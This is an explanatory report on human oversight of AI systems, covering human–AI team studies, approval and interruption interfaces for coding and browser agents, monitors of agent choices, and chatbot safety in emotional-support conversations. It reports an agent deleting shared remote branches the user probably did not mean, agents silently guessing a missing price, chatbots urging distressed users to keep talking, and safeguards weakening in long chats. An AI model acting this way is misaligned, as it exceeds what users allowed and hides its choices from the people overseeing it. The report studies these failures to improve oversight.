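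Evidence from code review at other firms is more encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. After coding agents arrived, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers and found that their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. But reviews changed in the same way in projects without agents, so the agents were probably not the cause.

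Neither study measured what share of the errors reviewers caught. They do suggest that although people approve single commands almost automatically, they don't oversee everything that way. In a code review, the reviewer can usually compare a finished change with its stated purpose.

### When the team does worse than the AI alone

A person who catches some of an AI's errors can still make the results worse overall by overruling correct outputs. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction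 for small samples.

People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In the same researchers' experiment with bird photos, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

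A little algebra shows how demanding this is. Suppose there are two possible answers and the AI is right with probability a. A person overrules its right answers with probability f and its wrong ones with probability o. The team is then right with probability

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)o,

which is higher than a only if o/f > a/(1 − a). For the hotel reviews, a/(1 − a) is 0.73/0.27, so people had to overrule wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they overruled right ones. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, they would need to do so at more than 99 times the rate. This is Bainbridge's problem in another form: the better the system gets, the more discriminating its overseer has to be.

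However, this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed error causes L units of harm and an unnecessary override causes c, the person reduces harm when o/f > [a/(1 − a)] × (c/L). With a 99% accurate system and a missed error that is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary override, the required ratio falls from 99 to 0.99. A person whose overrides are barely better than random could then reduce harm. In an experiment that scores accuracy, this person would do worse than the system alone, so the negative average in the meta-analysis is weaker evidence against oversight of rare, severe harms than it first appears.

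Vaccaro and colleagues also note that their result covers only the tasks that researchers chose to study. Most were decisions between fixed options. For tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero.

Newer evidence hasn't reversed the finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear effect in either direction in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone, a possible sign of improvement. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same group, found an average of −0.35 across 171 results that included the AI working alone. People still gained from having AI (g = 0.53). Results varied widely between studies in both reviews, so neither average is a good prediction for a particular product.

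*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the pessimistic conclusion comes from paying too little attention to human learning. This is a fair objection for people who use the same tool every day and find out when it was wrong, but it applies less to unfamiliar situations, where they have had no chance to learn how the system fails.

### A direct test with unfamiliar cases

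Most experiments of this kind test the AI on cases that resemble its training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argued that this favours the AI and hides what people could contribute. They expected people to be better at spotting the AI's mistakes on cases unlike its training data, and designed an experiment to test this.

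Liu and colleagues used three tasks. In two, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or would reoffend within two years. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography. The researchers trained simple models on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and on longer biographies. They then tested the models on similar cases and on younger defendants or shorter biographies. Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online, who each judged ten cases like the training data and ten unlike it. One group worked without AI help, and others saw the AI's prediction and an explanation of it.

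The table shows how accurate people and the AI were when each worked alone. Because half of the defendants in the test broke the terms or reoffended, guessing would score 50% on the first two tasks.

| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
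| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, the gap mostly shrank, as Liu and colleagues had predicted, but people with AI help never did significantly better than the AI alone. They roughly matched it in the two tasks about defendants and still did clearly worse in the profession task.

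The gap shrank mainly because the AI got worse, which makes the result less encouraging. In the pretrial task, the AI's accuracy fell by 13.4 points and unaided people's by 5, leaving both not far above guessing. By the earlier formula, the ratio people needed to beat the AI fell from about 2.2 to 1.2, so a team could match the AI without getting any better at detecting errors.

Liu and colleagues found that participants agreed less often with the AI's wrong predictions on unfamiliar defendants. In the pretrial task, this was also true of participants who never saw the predictions, so at least part of the difference must come from the cases themselves rather than from distrust of the AI. Participants who saw the predictions were more likely to give the same wrong answer than those who didn't, which looks like automation bias. This happened even on unfamiliar cases, where a designer would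 be counting on people to catch the AI's errors.

Some participants also got interactive explanations, which let them change a defendant's age or record and see how the prediction changed. In the two tasks about defendants, people found these more useful than fixed explanations, but they were no more accurate and no less likely to accept wrong predictions. Other interface designs may do better. People who used the interactive version were also more likely to name characteristics such as age or race as important to their decision. Liu and colleagues worry that the interactive version reinforced existing biases, although race was correlated with the outcome in the data on reoffending.

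The experiment is a limited guide to current systems. The participants weren't judges, the models were much simpler than a language model, and a 22-year-old defendant differs only slightly from the people aged 25 and over in the training data. People might notice a bizarre case more easily. Still, the experiment found little support for the assumption behind many oversight plans that people will make up for the AI's weakness on unfamiliar cases.

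### What people know that the system doesn't

In other experiments, people do improve on the AI's performance. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They did better even on questions that it couldn't solve by itself, which they could not have done by copying its answers. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a stronger one would leave people less room to improve on it.

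In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made the final decision on stock orders after a conventional algorithm and a language model had made suggestions. They did about 10% better than the better of the human-only and AI-only arrangements. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports a similar result for recommendations designed around how people would respond to them. People who received these recommendations made the best decision over 81% of the time and outperformed both unaided people and the algorithm. The algorithm's ordinary predictions gave people no such advantage.

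These experiments show that teams can beat the AI, but they don't isolate the most common reason given for keeping a person involved, which is that the person knows something the system doesn't. KnowNo, the robot system that asks for help, comes closer, because the person it asks knows which bowl they meant. The developers who pushed back against their coding agents in Tang and colleagues' study had a similar advantage, since they knew what they had asked for. This may also be why Claude Code's users reject so many plans and so few commands. They can judge a plan by comparing it with what they want, but to judge a command they often need to know what it will do inside a system that the agent has been changing.

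In the formula, private knowledge raises o without raising f, because it gives the person a reason to overrule particular answers. For any oversight role, it therefore helps to ask what information the person has that the system lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient can contradict a tool that was given only the scan, but a remote assistant watching the car's own video has much less private knowledge to draw on.

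## Which interface designs help people notice and correct failures?

A developer whose agent is about to delete files may have information the agent lacks, such as which files a colleague still needs. An approval prompt makes poor use of that information if it shows a command the developer can't interpret, or if the developer has already answered dozens of prompts that day. Designers can improve the interface by asking people about things they know while they can still change the outcome. There are several ways to do this, and all of them take time or attention.

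### Fewer, larger decisions

An interface can ask users to approve a whole plan, which combines many actions into one decision. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. Constant small requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

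Users may reject many of an AI's plans without spotting the flaws in them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking users questions would help them spot flaws. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before seeing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, and another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

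The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Combining them with the "what if" questions didn't help and may have made things worse. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so designers can't rely on user ratings to choose between such features.

Even after the user approves a sound plan, the agent can make mistakes while carrying it out, such as making up a figure that a web page lacks.

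### Judging before seeing the answer

These questions are a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept an output. In a stricter version, people record their own answer before they see the system's, so that the system's answer can't influence theirs.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes evidence that forcing functions reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations did. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. But three forcing functions failed in an experiment where 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

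Recording people's judgments before they see the system's answer also lets the organisation compare those judgments with their final decisions. Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial could have measured how often the coding agent changed specialists' minds if the specialists had written down a choice before seeing the agent's.

However, the person then has to do the task, which removes much of the reason for automating it. This may be acceptable for a diagnosis but not for hundreds of commands. Ghosh and colleagues, citing earlier research, also note that users tend to find the most effective forcing functions frustrating.

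### Watching and interrupting

A person can also let an agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) indicates that Claude Code's users move in this direction as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

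Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than neglect. That is plausible, but not every interruption catches an error. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because users had what they needed. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they provide such context or corrections in about 3% of turns. The data don't show how many errors they missed. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

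*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, found that about 69% interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary and 31% review changes step by step, but 40% let agents run with little active monitoring. Around 42% sometimes cut back or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because they are short of time, tired or overloaded with information.

An agent can also stop itself to ask the user for input. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), followed by clarifying a vague request (13%) and getting approval (11%).

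Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A complex task may also be a familiar one, and an agent that doesn't detect that it has misread a request has no reason to ask for clarification.

Anthropic advises regulators not to require human approval of every action. The company has an interest in selling agents that need fewer approvals, but academic researchers Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. They argue that a person who must approve every output becomes a step in the process, and that routine approval provides no oversight.

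However, interrupting works only if harm develops slowly enough for someone to react, and a command that deletes a database can finish before anyone reads it.

### Stopping before irreversible steps

Interfaces can ask for approval only before irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible. This figure is rough because Claude classified the actions from limited context.

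If a system asked only about such actions, it would make about eight requests in a run of 1,000 actions. If one of the 1,000 actions is dangerous and is among those eight, the reviewer imagined earlier, who suspects 90% of dangerous actions and 5% of safe ones, would average 0.9 correct suspicions and 0.35 false ones. About seven in ten suspicions would be right, so each would be worth investigating.

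The system has to identify which actions are irreversible, and that can depend on the circumstances. In Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their code, one reset command discards any changes not yet saved to the project's history, but is harmless if there are none. Anthropic now gives Claude Code's automatic checker information about whether there are unsaved changes before such a command runs. In unfamiliar software, an agent may not detect that clicking a button has an effect it can't undo.

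The form of an approval request also affects whether people read it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests adding friction, such as an extra click, at critical points. But people who approve 97% of prompts will probably learn to make the extra click habitually too. A request to choose between two described outcomes is harder to answer without reading.

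Designers can also make more actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs, recycle bins and changes made in stages. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check because, according to Anthropic, people can review those edits through version control. Undo can't make a published password secret again. Even for reversible actions, it requires storage and sometimes delay, and somebody has to notice the error while the old version still exists.

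### Showing what the system chose

Glassman and Kummerfeld (2024), in *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, argue that guidelines for AI products concentrate on making errors easy to dismiss or correct, although people must first notice them. For example, users can see when a spam filter lets junk into the inbox, but not when it hides a real message. They define an AI-resilient interface as one that helps people notice the choices a system has made and gives them enough context to judge those choices.

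Glassman found a less obvious example when she searched Google for how the chance of fraternal twins changes with the mother's age. Two automatic answers gave rates of 5% to 7% for women over 35 and seemed to confirm each other. Both relied on the same source, whose figures covered only pregnancies after fertility treatment, in which clinics often transfer several embryos. The answers also left out the rate for younger women, which was even higher. Nothing in the search results revealed these omissions. When she searched for folate doses in pregnancy, two answers differed tenfold, which led her to open the sources.

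Glassman and Kummerfeld's main example of a resilient design shows the full text of a document instead of a summary, with the words the system judges less important in lighter grey. Readers who disagree with the system's choice can still read the grey words. In user studies, people using this design answered comprehension questions more accurately and in less time than people reading the full document in ordinary text. This comparison doesn't show how the design performs against a short summary, which is quicker to read. An earlier version let users hide the lightest words, so, as with a summary, they could no longer see what the system had left out.

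An agent may make hundreds of choices, and showing all of them overwhelms people. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a technology firm could edit its plan, watch it work and take over. One task was to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. Only two participants noticed that it had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residents could get different prices.

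The researchers then tried shorter displays. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

In a final study with twelve people, an improved version of the list helped participants find errors faster but hardly changed their accuracy (Hedges' g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before (g = 0.85). A clear display can therefore reassure people without making them more accurate, although twelve participants are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy.

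Another model could pick out the choices worth showing. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for monitors that look for important decisions an agent never showed the user and for evidence the user can check. Glassman and Kummerfeld object to relying on a model for this, because it may be confidently wrong about what matters. Checkable evidence reduces that risk for the choices the monitor reports, but not for those it overlooks.

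### Planted errors

An organisation can also put known errors into an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls these errors "canaries" and suggests that reviewers who miss them could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers was in effect a test of this kind, but it didn't examine whether regular tests improve attention.

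There is some reason to expect planted errors to help, because reviewers would see dangerous-looking commands more often. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 commands, one of them dangerous, and the organisation adds 20 dangerous-looking ones that can't run. The same reviewer would suspect about 19 commands correctly and 50 wrongly, so more than one in four suspicions would be right.

Planted errors take time to review, and scores for individuals are imprecise. Somebody who catches 10 of 20 may have a true catch rate between about 30% and 70%. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could reuse to judge performance. People may then try to raise their scores, for instance by learning what planted errors look like. Planted errors also cover only the kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of.

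### Supporting the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that long use of AI wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires, so a better interface is not enough. They want developers to build in friction and group related actions for review, and employers to change the job itself. Overseers would regularly do the underlying task without AI, take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts. Employers would also drop output targets that discourage careful review. Breaks and rotations are useful because they don't depend on overseers noticing their own fatigue.

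One proposal is that the overseer should not be someone who benefits from approving the output. This has a drawback when only the user knows what the request meant. For example, a developer who asks an agent for help wants the work to be approved, but a separate reviewer would have to ask the developer what the work was for.

The paper is a position paper, and its proposals come mostly from research on other kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues consider several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas people using an agent are expected to authorize a series of actions while it is working. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The rise in interruptions among Claude Code's users suggests that people are adapting somewhat, though not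 necessarily enough.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs, which others expect to solve the problem, are necessary but not enough, because people need to pay attention to use them, and long use of a system reduces that attention. In the final Magentic-UI study, a better display saved time but barely affected accuracy, which gives their argument some support.

Nobody has demonstrated the more radical claim that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems with human intentions. Users also have different and sometimes conflicting needs, and even a perfectly obedient agent could not have priced the aquarium passes correctly without learning where the family lived.

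### Oversight as work

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) examined what overseeing an AI system is like as a job, through workshops with twelve people who had graded work in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading everything, which they found inefficient and frustrating.

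The participants then designed interfaces on paper. Two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for each test because the buttons encouraged regrading. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, for example to find students who had narrowly failed or grades the AI was least certain about. Sorting by certainty saves time, but it puts the AI's confident mistakes last. Adding a random sample of the other answers to the review would give reviewers some chance of finding them.

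The researchers turned the results into twelve design considerations, including making the overseer's role clear, showing the effect of interventions and keeping the workload manageable. These considerations can conflict. For example, showing the number of unchecked answers is useful feedback, but it may push people back into checking every answer.

A three-month study by Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors who reviewed a learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their feedback had any effect. In week nine, the researchers made six changes. The tutors most valued a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They were less interested in tools for saving conversations and messaging students.

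The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions once in response to the tutors' feedback. The tutors appreciated this, but one change was not enough to convince them that their work mattered. They had also been giving contradictory feedback because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, which no interface can decide for them. The study is mainly a source of ideas, since only eight tutors took part and they used the new features for about three weeks. It examined their experience of the work rather than how many errors they caught.

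### Redesigning one approval

Anthropic describes a case, adapted from its log of internal incidents, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code project. Local branches are on a developer's computer, and remote ones are on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

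A flow that asks about every action would show the user several prompts without ever asking which branches they meant. A better one could work like this:

| Stage | Approving every action | Redesigned flow |
|---|---|---|
| Find branches | Separate prompts to list and filter them | No prompt, since reading changes nothing |
| Decide what to delete | No prompt, and the agent chooses remote branches | One question: local branches only, or shared ones too? |
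| Delete | A prompt with a long command | The tool deletes the chosen branches and can restore them for 30 days |

In a hypothetical case, the system might tell the user alongside the question that deleting 12 old local branches loses no code because their changes are already in the main version, and that four of the 31 shared branches contain colleagues' work that exists nowhere else. "Local only" is the default. If the user also chooses the shared branches, the next screen lists those four first and leaves them out of the deletion unless the user adds them.

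The user knows what they meant by "old branches", so their answer gives the agent information it lacks. The counts should come directly from Git, because an agent that has misread the request may write a summary that fits its misreading. The tool should also create the restore point, in case the agent doesn't.

This flow still misses some failures. Suppose an overnight job builds the company's product from one of the 27 remaining shared branches. The branch is old and its changes are in the main version, so Git's data give no reason to keep it, and the user may not know about the job. If the branch is deleted, the build fails the next morning, and somebody has to work out why and restore the branch.

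### Tests on unfamiliar cases

Few experiments include surprises like the overnight job. Ghosh and colleagues used routine writing tasks, and the later Magentic-UI studies used questions with known answers. Anthropic's planted command was a familiar kind of danger, and its usage data don't separate familiar situations from unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues did test interactive explanations in cases with unfamiliar defendants, but the explanations did not make people more accurate.

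*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer to testing whether watching an agent and approving its actions help people catch unfamiliar failures. In part of the study, people watched an agent use deceptive interfaces and could approve or veto its actions. But many people already know tricks such as a preselected paid extra, so a deceptive page may be more familiar to them than a new kind of software failure. According to *AI Watchdog*, no known study had yet tested cognitive forcing against manipulation in long AI conversations.

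Undo and staged execution have little experimental support even in routine cases, but they require the least foresight. A reviewer has to recognize a danger before it happens, whereas developers whose build breaks because a branch was deleted can still restore the branch if they notice the problem and trace it to the deletion within 30 days.

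## How should a chatbot behave when people use it for something it was not built for?

A chatbot cannot take back a reply once someone in distress has read it. No one reviews the reply before the person sees it, and the EU's AI Act does not require anyone to oversee a private person's conversations. The first safeguard is therefore how the model itself behaves. Emotional support is a good test because many people now use general chatbots for it and OpenAI has published detailed figures on what goes wrong.

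### Is emotional support still an unintended use?

In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that one in five adults under 30 used them for emotional support.

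Broader questions produce higher figures. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have some significant emotional or social tie with AI. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) covers a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, 33% of whom had an AI companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three quarters of those with an AI companion must have had such a friendship too.

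Americans tend to be pessimistic about the use of chatbots for loneliness. In a June 2026 Pew survey covered in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 39% thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them this way, and 19% thought the opposite. These figures measure opinion and are weak evidence of what happens to the users.

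Emotional support is such a common use of chatbots that it is hard to call it unintended. OpenAI itself wrote in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that ChatGPT can provide "a supportive space" for people to process their feelings.

Crisis care is different from other unintended uses. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, distinguishes general chatbots from mental health apps built for a clinical purpose. But a conversation can move from ordinary sadness to a crisis without crossing a clear dividing line. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company calls such conversations extremely rare, but 0.15% is 150,000 people a week for every 100 million users.

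### Why short tests missed the problem

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI said this happens because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation gets longer.

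Most tests have not covered long conversations. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, studies mostly send a chatbot one message written by a researcher and grade the reply. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes one of the most thorough of these studies, in which McBain and colleagues put 30 questions to three chatbots 100 times each. The 9,000 replies show precisely how the chatbots answer an opening question, but not how they respond after hundreds of messages.

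A model's behaviour can change over a long conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open-weight models, which mostly responded safely on the first turn. In longer exchanges, the share of safe responses fell as low as 15%. The simulated users were deliberately pursuing harmful goals, so these results are weak evidence of how often safeguards fail for someone who simply wants to talk. Persona drift, a model's movement away from its trained character during a conversation, may also contribute to changes in behaviour.

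The evidence of danger can also be spread over many messages, each harmless by itself. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) points out that most evaluations put the distress into a single message, which makes it easier to recognize. Even then, the review of suicide risk assessment found that older chatbots matched clinical benchmarks reasonably well when the risk was very low or very high, but systematically failed at intermediate levels. A conversation that gets worse gradually may stay at those levels for most of its length.

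A longer conversation is more likely to include a serious error, even if the model doesn't get any worse. Suppose each reply has a 0.5% chance of being seriously wrong, so the model passes 99.5% of single-message tests. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 replies is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Some harm doesn't show up in any single reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It also lists compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, which can all happen even if the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. These problems may have started before the heavy chatbot use, so tests that follow people over time would be more informative than a transcript.

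### What OpenAI changed

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, trained the model on them, and moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It estimated that replies falling short of the guides became 65% to 80% less common.

OpenAI also tested the model on difficult conversations. The first two columns of figures below show the share of replies that met OpenAI's guides, according to an automated grader. The last column shows the reduction in undesired replies compared with the older GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians.

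| Subject | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 | Reduction compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The clinicians' figures look less impressive, although the comparison is with a different model. They are probably the better measure, because the automated grader checks the model against the same guides that OpenAI used to train it. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the remaining "failures" are replies that another expert would have accepted.

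OpenAI built a new test for long conversations from realistic scenarios that it expected to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement whether the 95% figure refers to replies or whole conversations. If it refers to replies, a long conversation could still contain several bad ones.

None of this helps if someone mentions suicide on Monday and asks an ordinary-looking question in a new chat on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a method for such cases, in which a separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of risk. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. A note from Monday's chat could lead ChatGPT to withhold dangerous details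 on Thursday and ask how the person is.

In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the May 2026 changes improved them by 50% and 16%, respectively. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

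The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistake in a note can affect later conversations. For example, if a novelist asks about a suicidal character, the note could describe the novelist as suicidal.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid when the condition is rare. Suppose 150 of 100,000 users show explicit signs of suicidal intent, and a detector flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It flags 135 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so about one flag in eight is correct. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and accepts some false alarms to find more of the dangerous conversations. That seems reasonable if a flag only makes ChatGPT more careful. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries.

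Outside researchers have tested the idea of following a whole conversation. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) evaluated a safety layer that does this. The layer's labels agreed almost perfectly with those of human annotators on whether a conversation contained a risk, but less well on when the risk first appeared. A late warning is better than none, but it can't change the replies the person has already read. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) varies how a simulated teenager responds within the same scenario, because a chatbot may begin safely and then give way when the teenager resists its advice, a failure that a test counting refusals would miss.

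### Ways to respond

Suppose someone has used a chatbot for weeks to write job applications. One night they write that they have stopped sleeping and can't see the point any more. The chatbot could refuse to discuss it, state its limits and continue, ask what they mean, encourage them to talk to another person, or contact a human service itself.

Refusing prevents bad advice, but the person may have no other source of help. *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* suggests that chatbots may appeal especially to people who face stigma, cost, distance or delays in getting professional care. We don't know how often refusing makes things worse, but it is a poor default for a system that so many people already confide in. The chatbot can refuse a dangerous request, such as one for self-harm instructions, and keep talking to the person.

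It is honest and easy for a chatbot to state its limits ("I'm not a therapist"), but people can ignore the statement, as they can a warning in a car manual. It also doesn't improve the chatbot's next reply. Continuing the conversation is harmful if the chatbot encourages the person to rely on it. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* cites a study in which models were more likely to acknowledge suicide risk after several disclosures, but 14% of responses still urged the user to keep interacting.

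Asking what the person meant may be the most useful first step here, because "can't see the point" could be about the job applications. According to *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, a clinically adequate reply to someone who may be suicidal has to establish whether the danger is immediate. A model that only offers sympathy can seem kind but miss that danger. However, people may not answer truthfully, and a model that asks about suicide whenever someone is sad may teach them to avoid the subject.

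Referring people to a friend, doctor or crisis line can get them help that a chatbot can't give, but these referrals can become automatic. In one study in the review of suicide risk assessment, GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran described to it, regardless of urgency, which doesn't help anyone decide who needs to be admitted. Telling someone to talk to their family can even be dangerous if a family member is abusing them.

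A referral is also weaker than a robotaxi's request for help, which goes to someone whose job is to answer it. A chatbot that gives a hotline number leaves the person to call, and it usually gets no information about whether they did.

In a real handover, the company itself contacts someone. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review flagged conversations, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. If a teenager with a linked account may be in acute distress, the company may notify the parents without giving them access to the conversation. OpenAI also announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

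A handover could save a life, but a false alarm reveals something private to a parent or brings police to the door. People who expect either outcome may stop confiding in anyone. Reviewing flags also takes a lot of staff. With 100 million weekly users, the invented detector above would produce about 1.1 million flags a week. At ten minutes each, these would need about 4,700 full-time reviewers, and a week with unusually many flags could create a queue like the one in the San Francisco blackout.

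For the person with the job applications, it therefore makes sense to ask directly, stay in the conversation and suggest someone they could talk to that night. These steps do little harm if the model has misunderstood. Contacting someone else without the person's agreement is much harder to reverse, so it should require strong evidence and a human decision.

### What developers tell their models

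Developers can't write an instruction for every message outside a chatbot's intended use, so they also publish general guidance on how a model should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganized version of this guidance on October 29, 2026. Under its five values, the model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. When instructions from OpenAI, an app's developer and the user conflict, a chain of command determines which apply. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

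*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's central passage on situations the user did not fully anticipate. According to the passage, a model that follows instructions only literally fails in these situations, where it could be most useful. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the person's. Under the Spec, the model should help people reflect without making the decision for them. For example, if someone wants to send an angry message to their sister, the model can mention that they might regret it tomorrow, but it should not treat that prediction as the person's decision.

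Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Difficult cases are common in emotional support. For example, a user might ask ChatGPT never to mention therapists again, then seem much worse a week later. Respecting the request supports the user's agency, but mentioning therapists anyway may reduce harm, and the five values don't determine which matters more.

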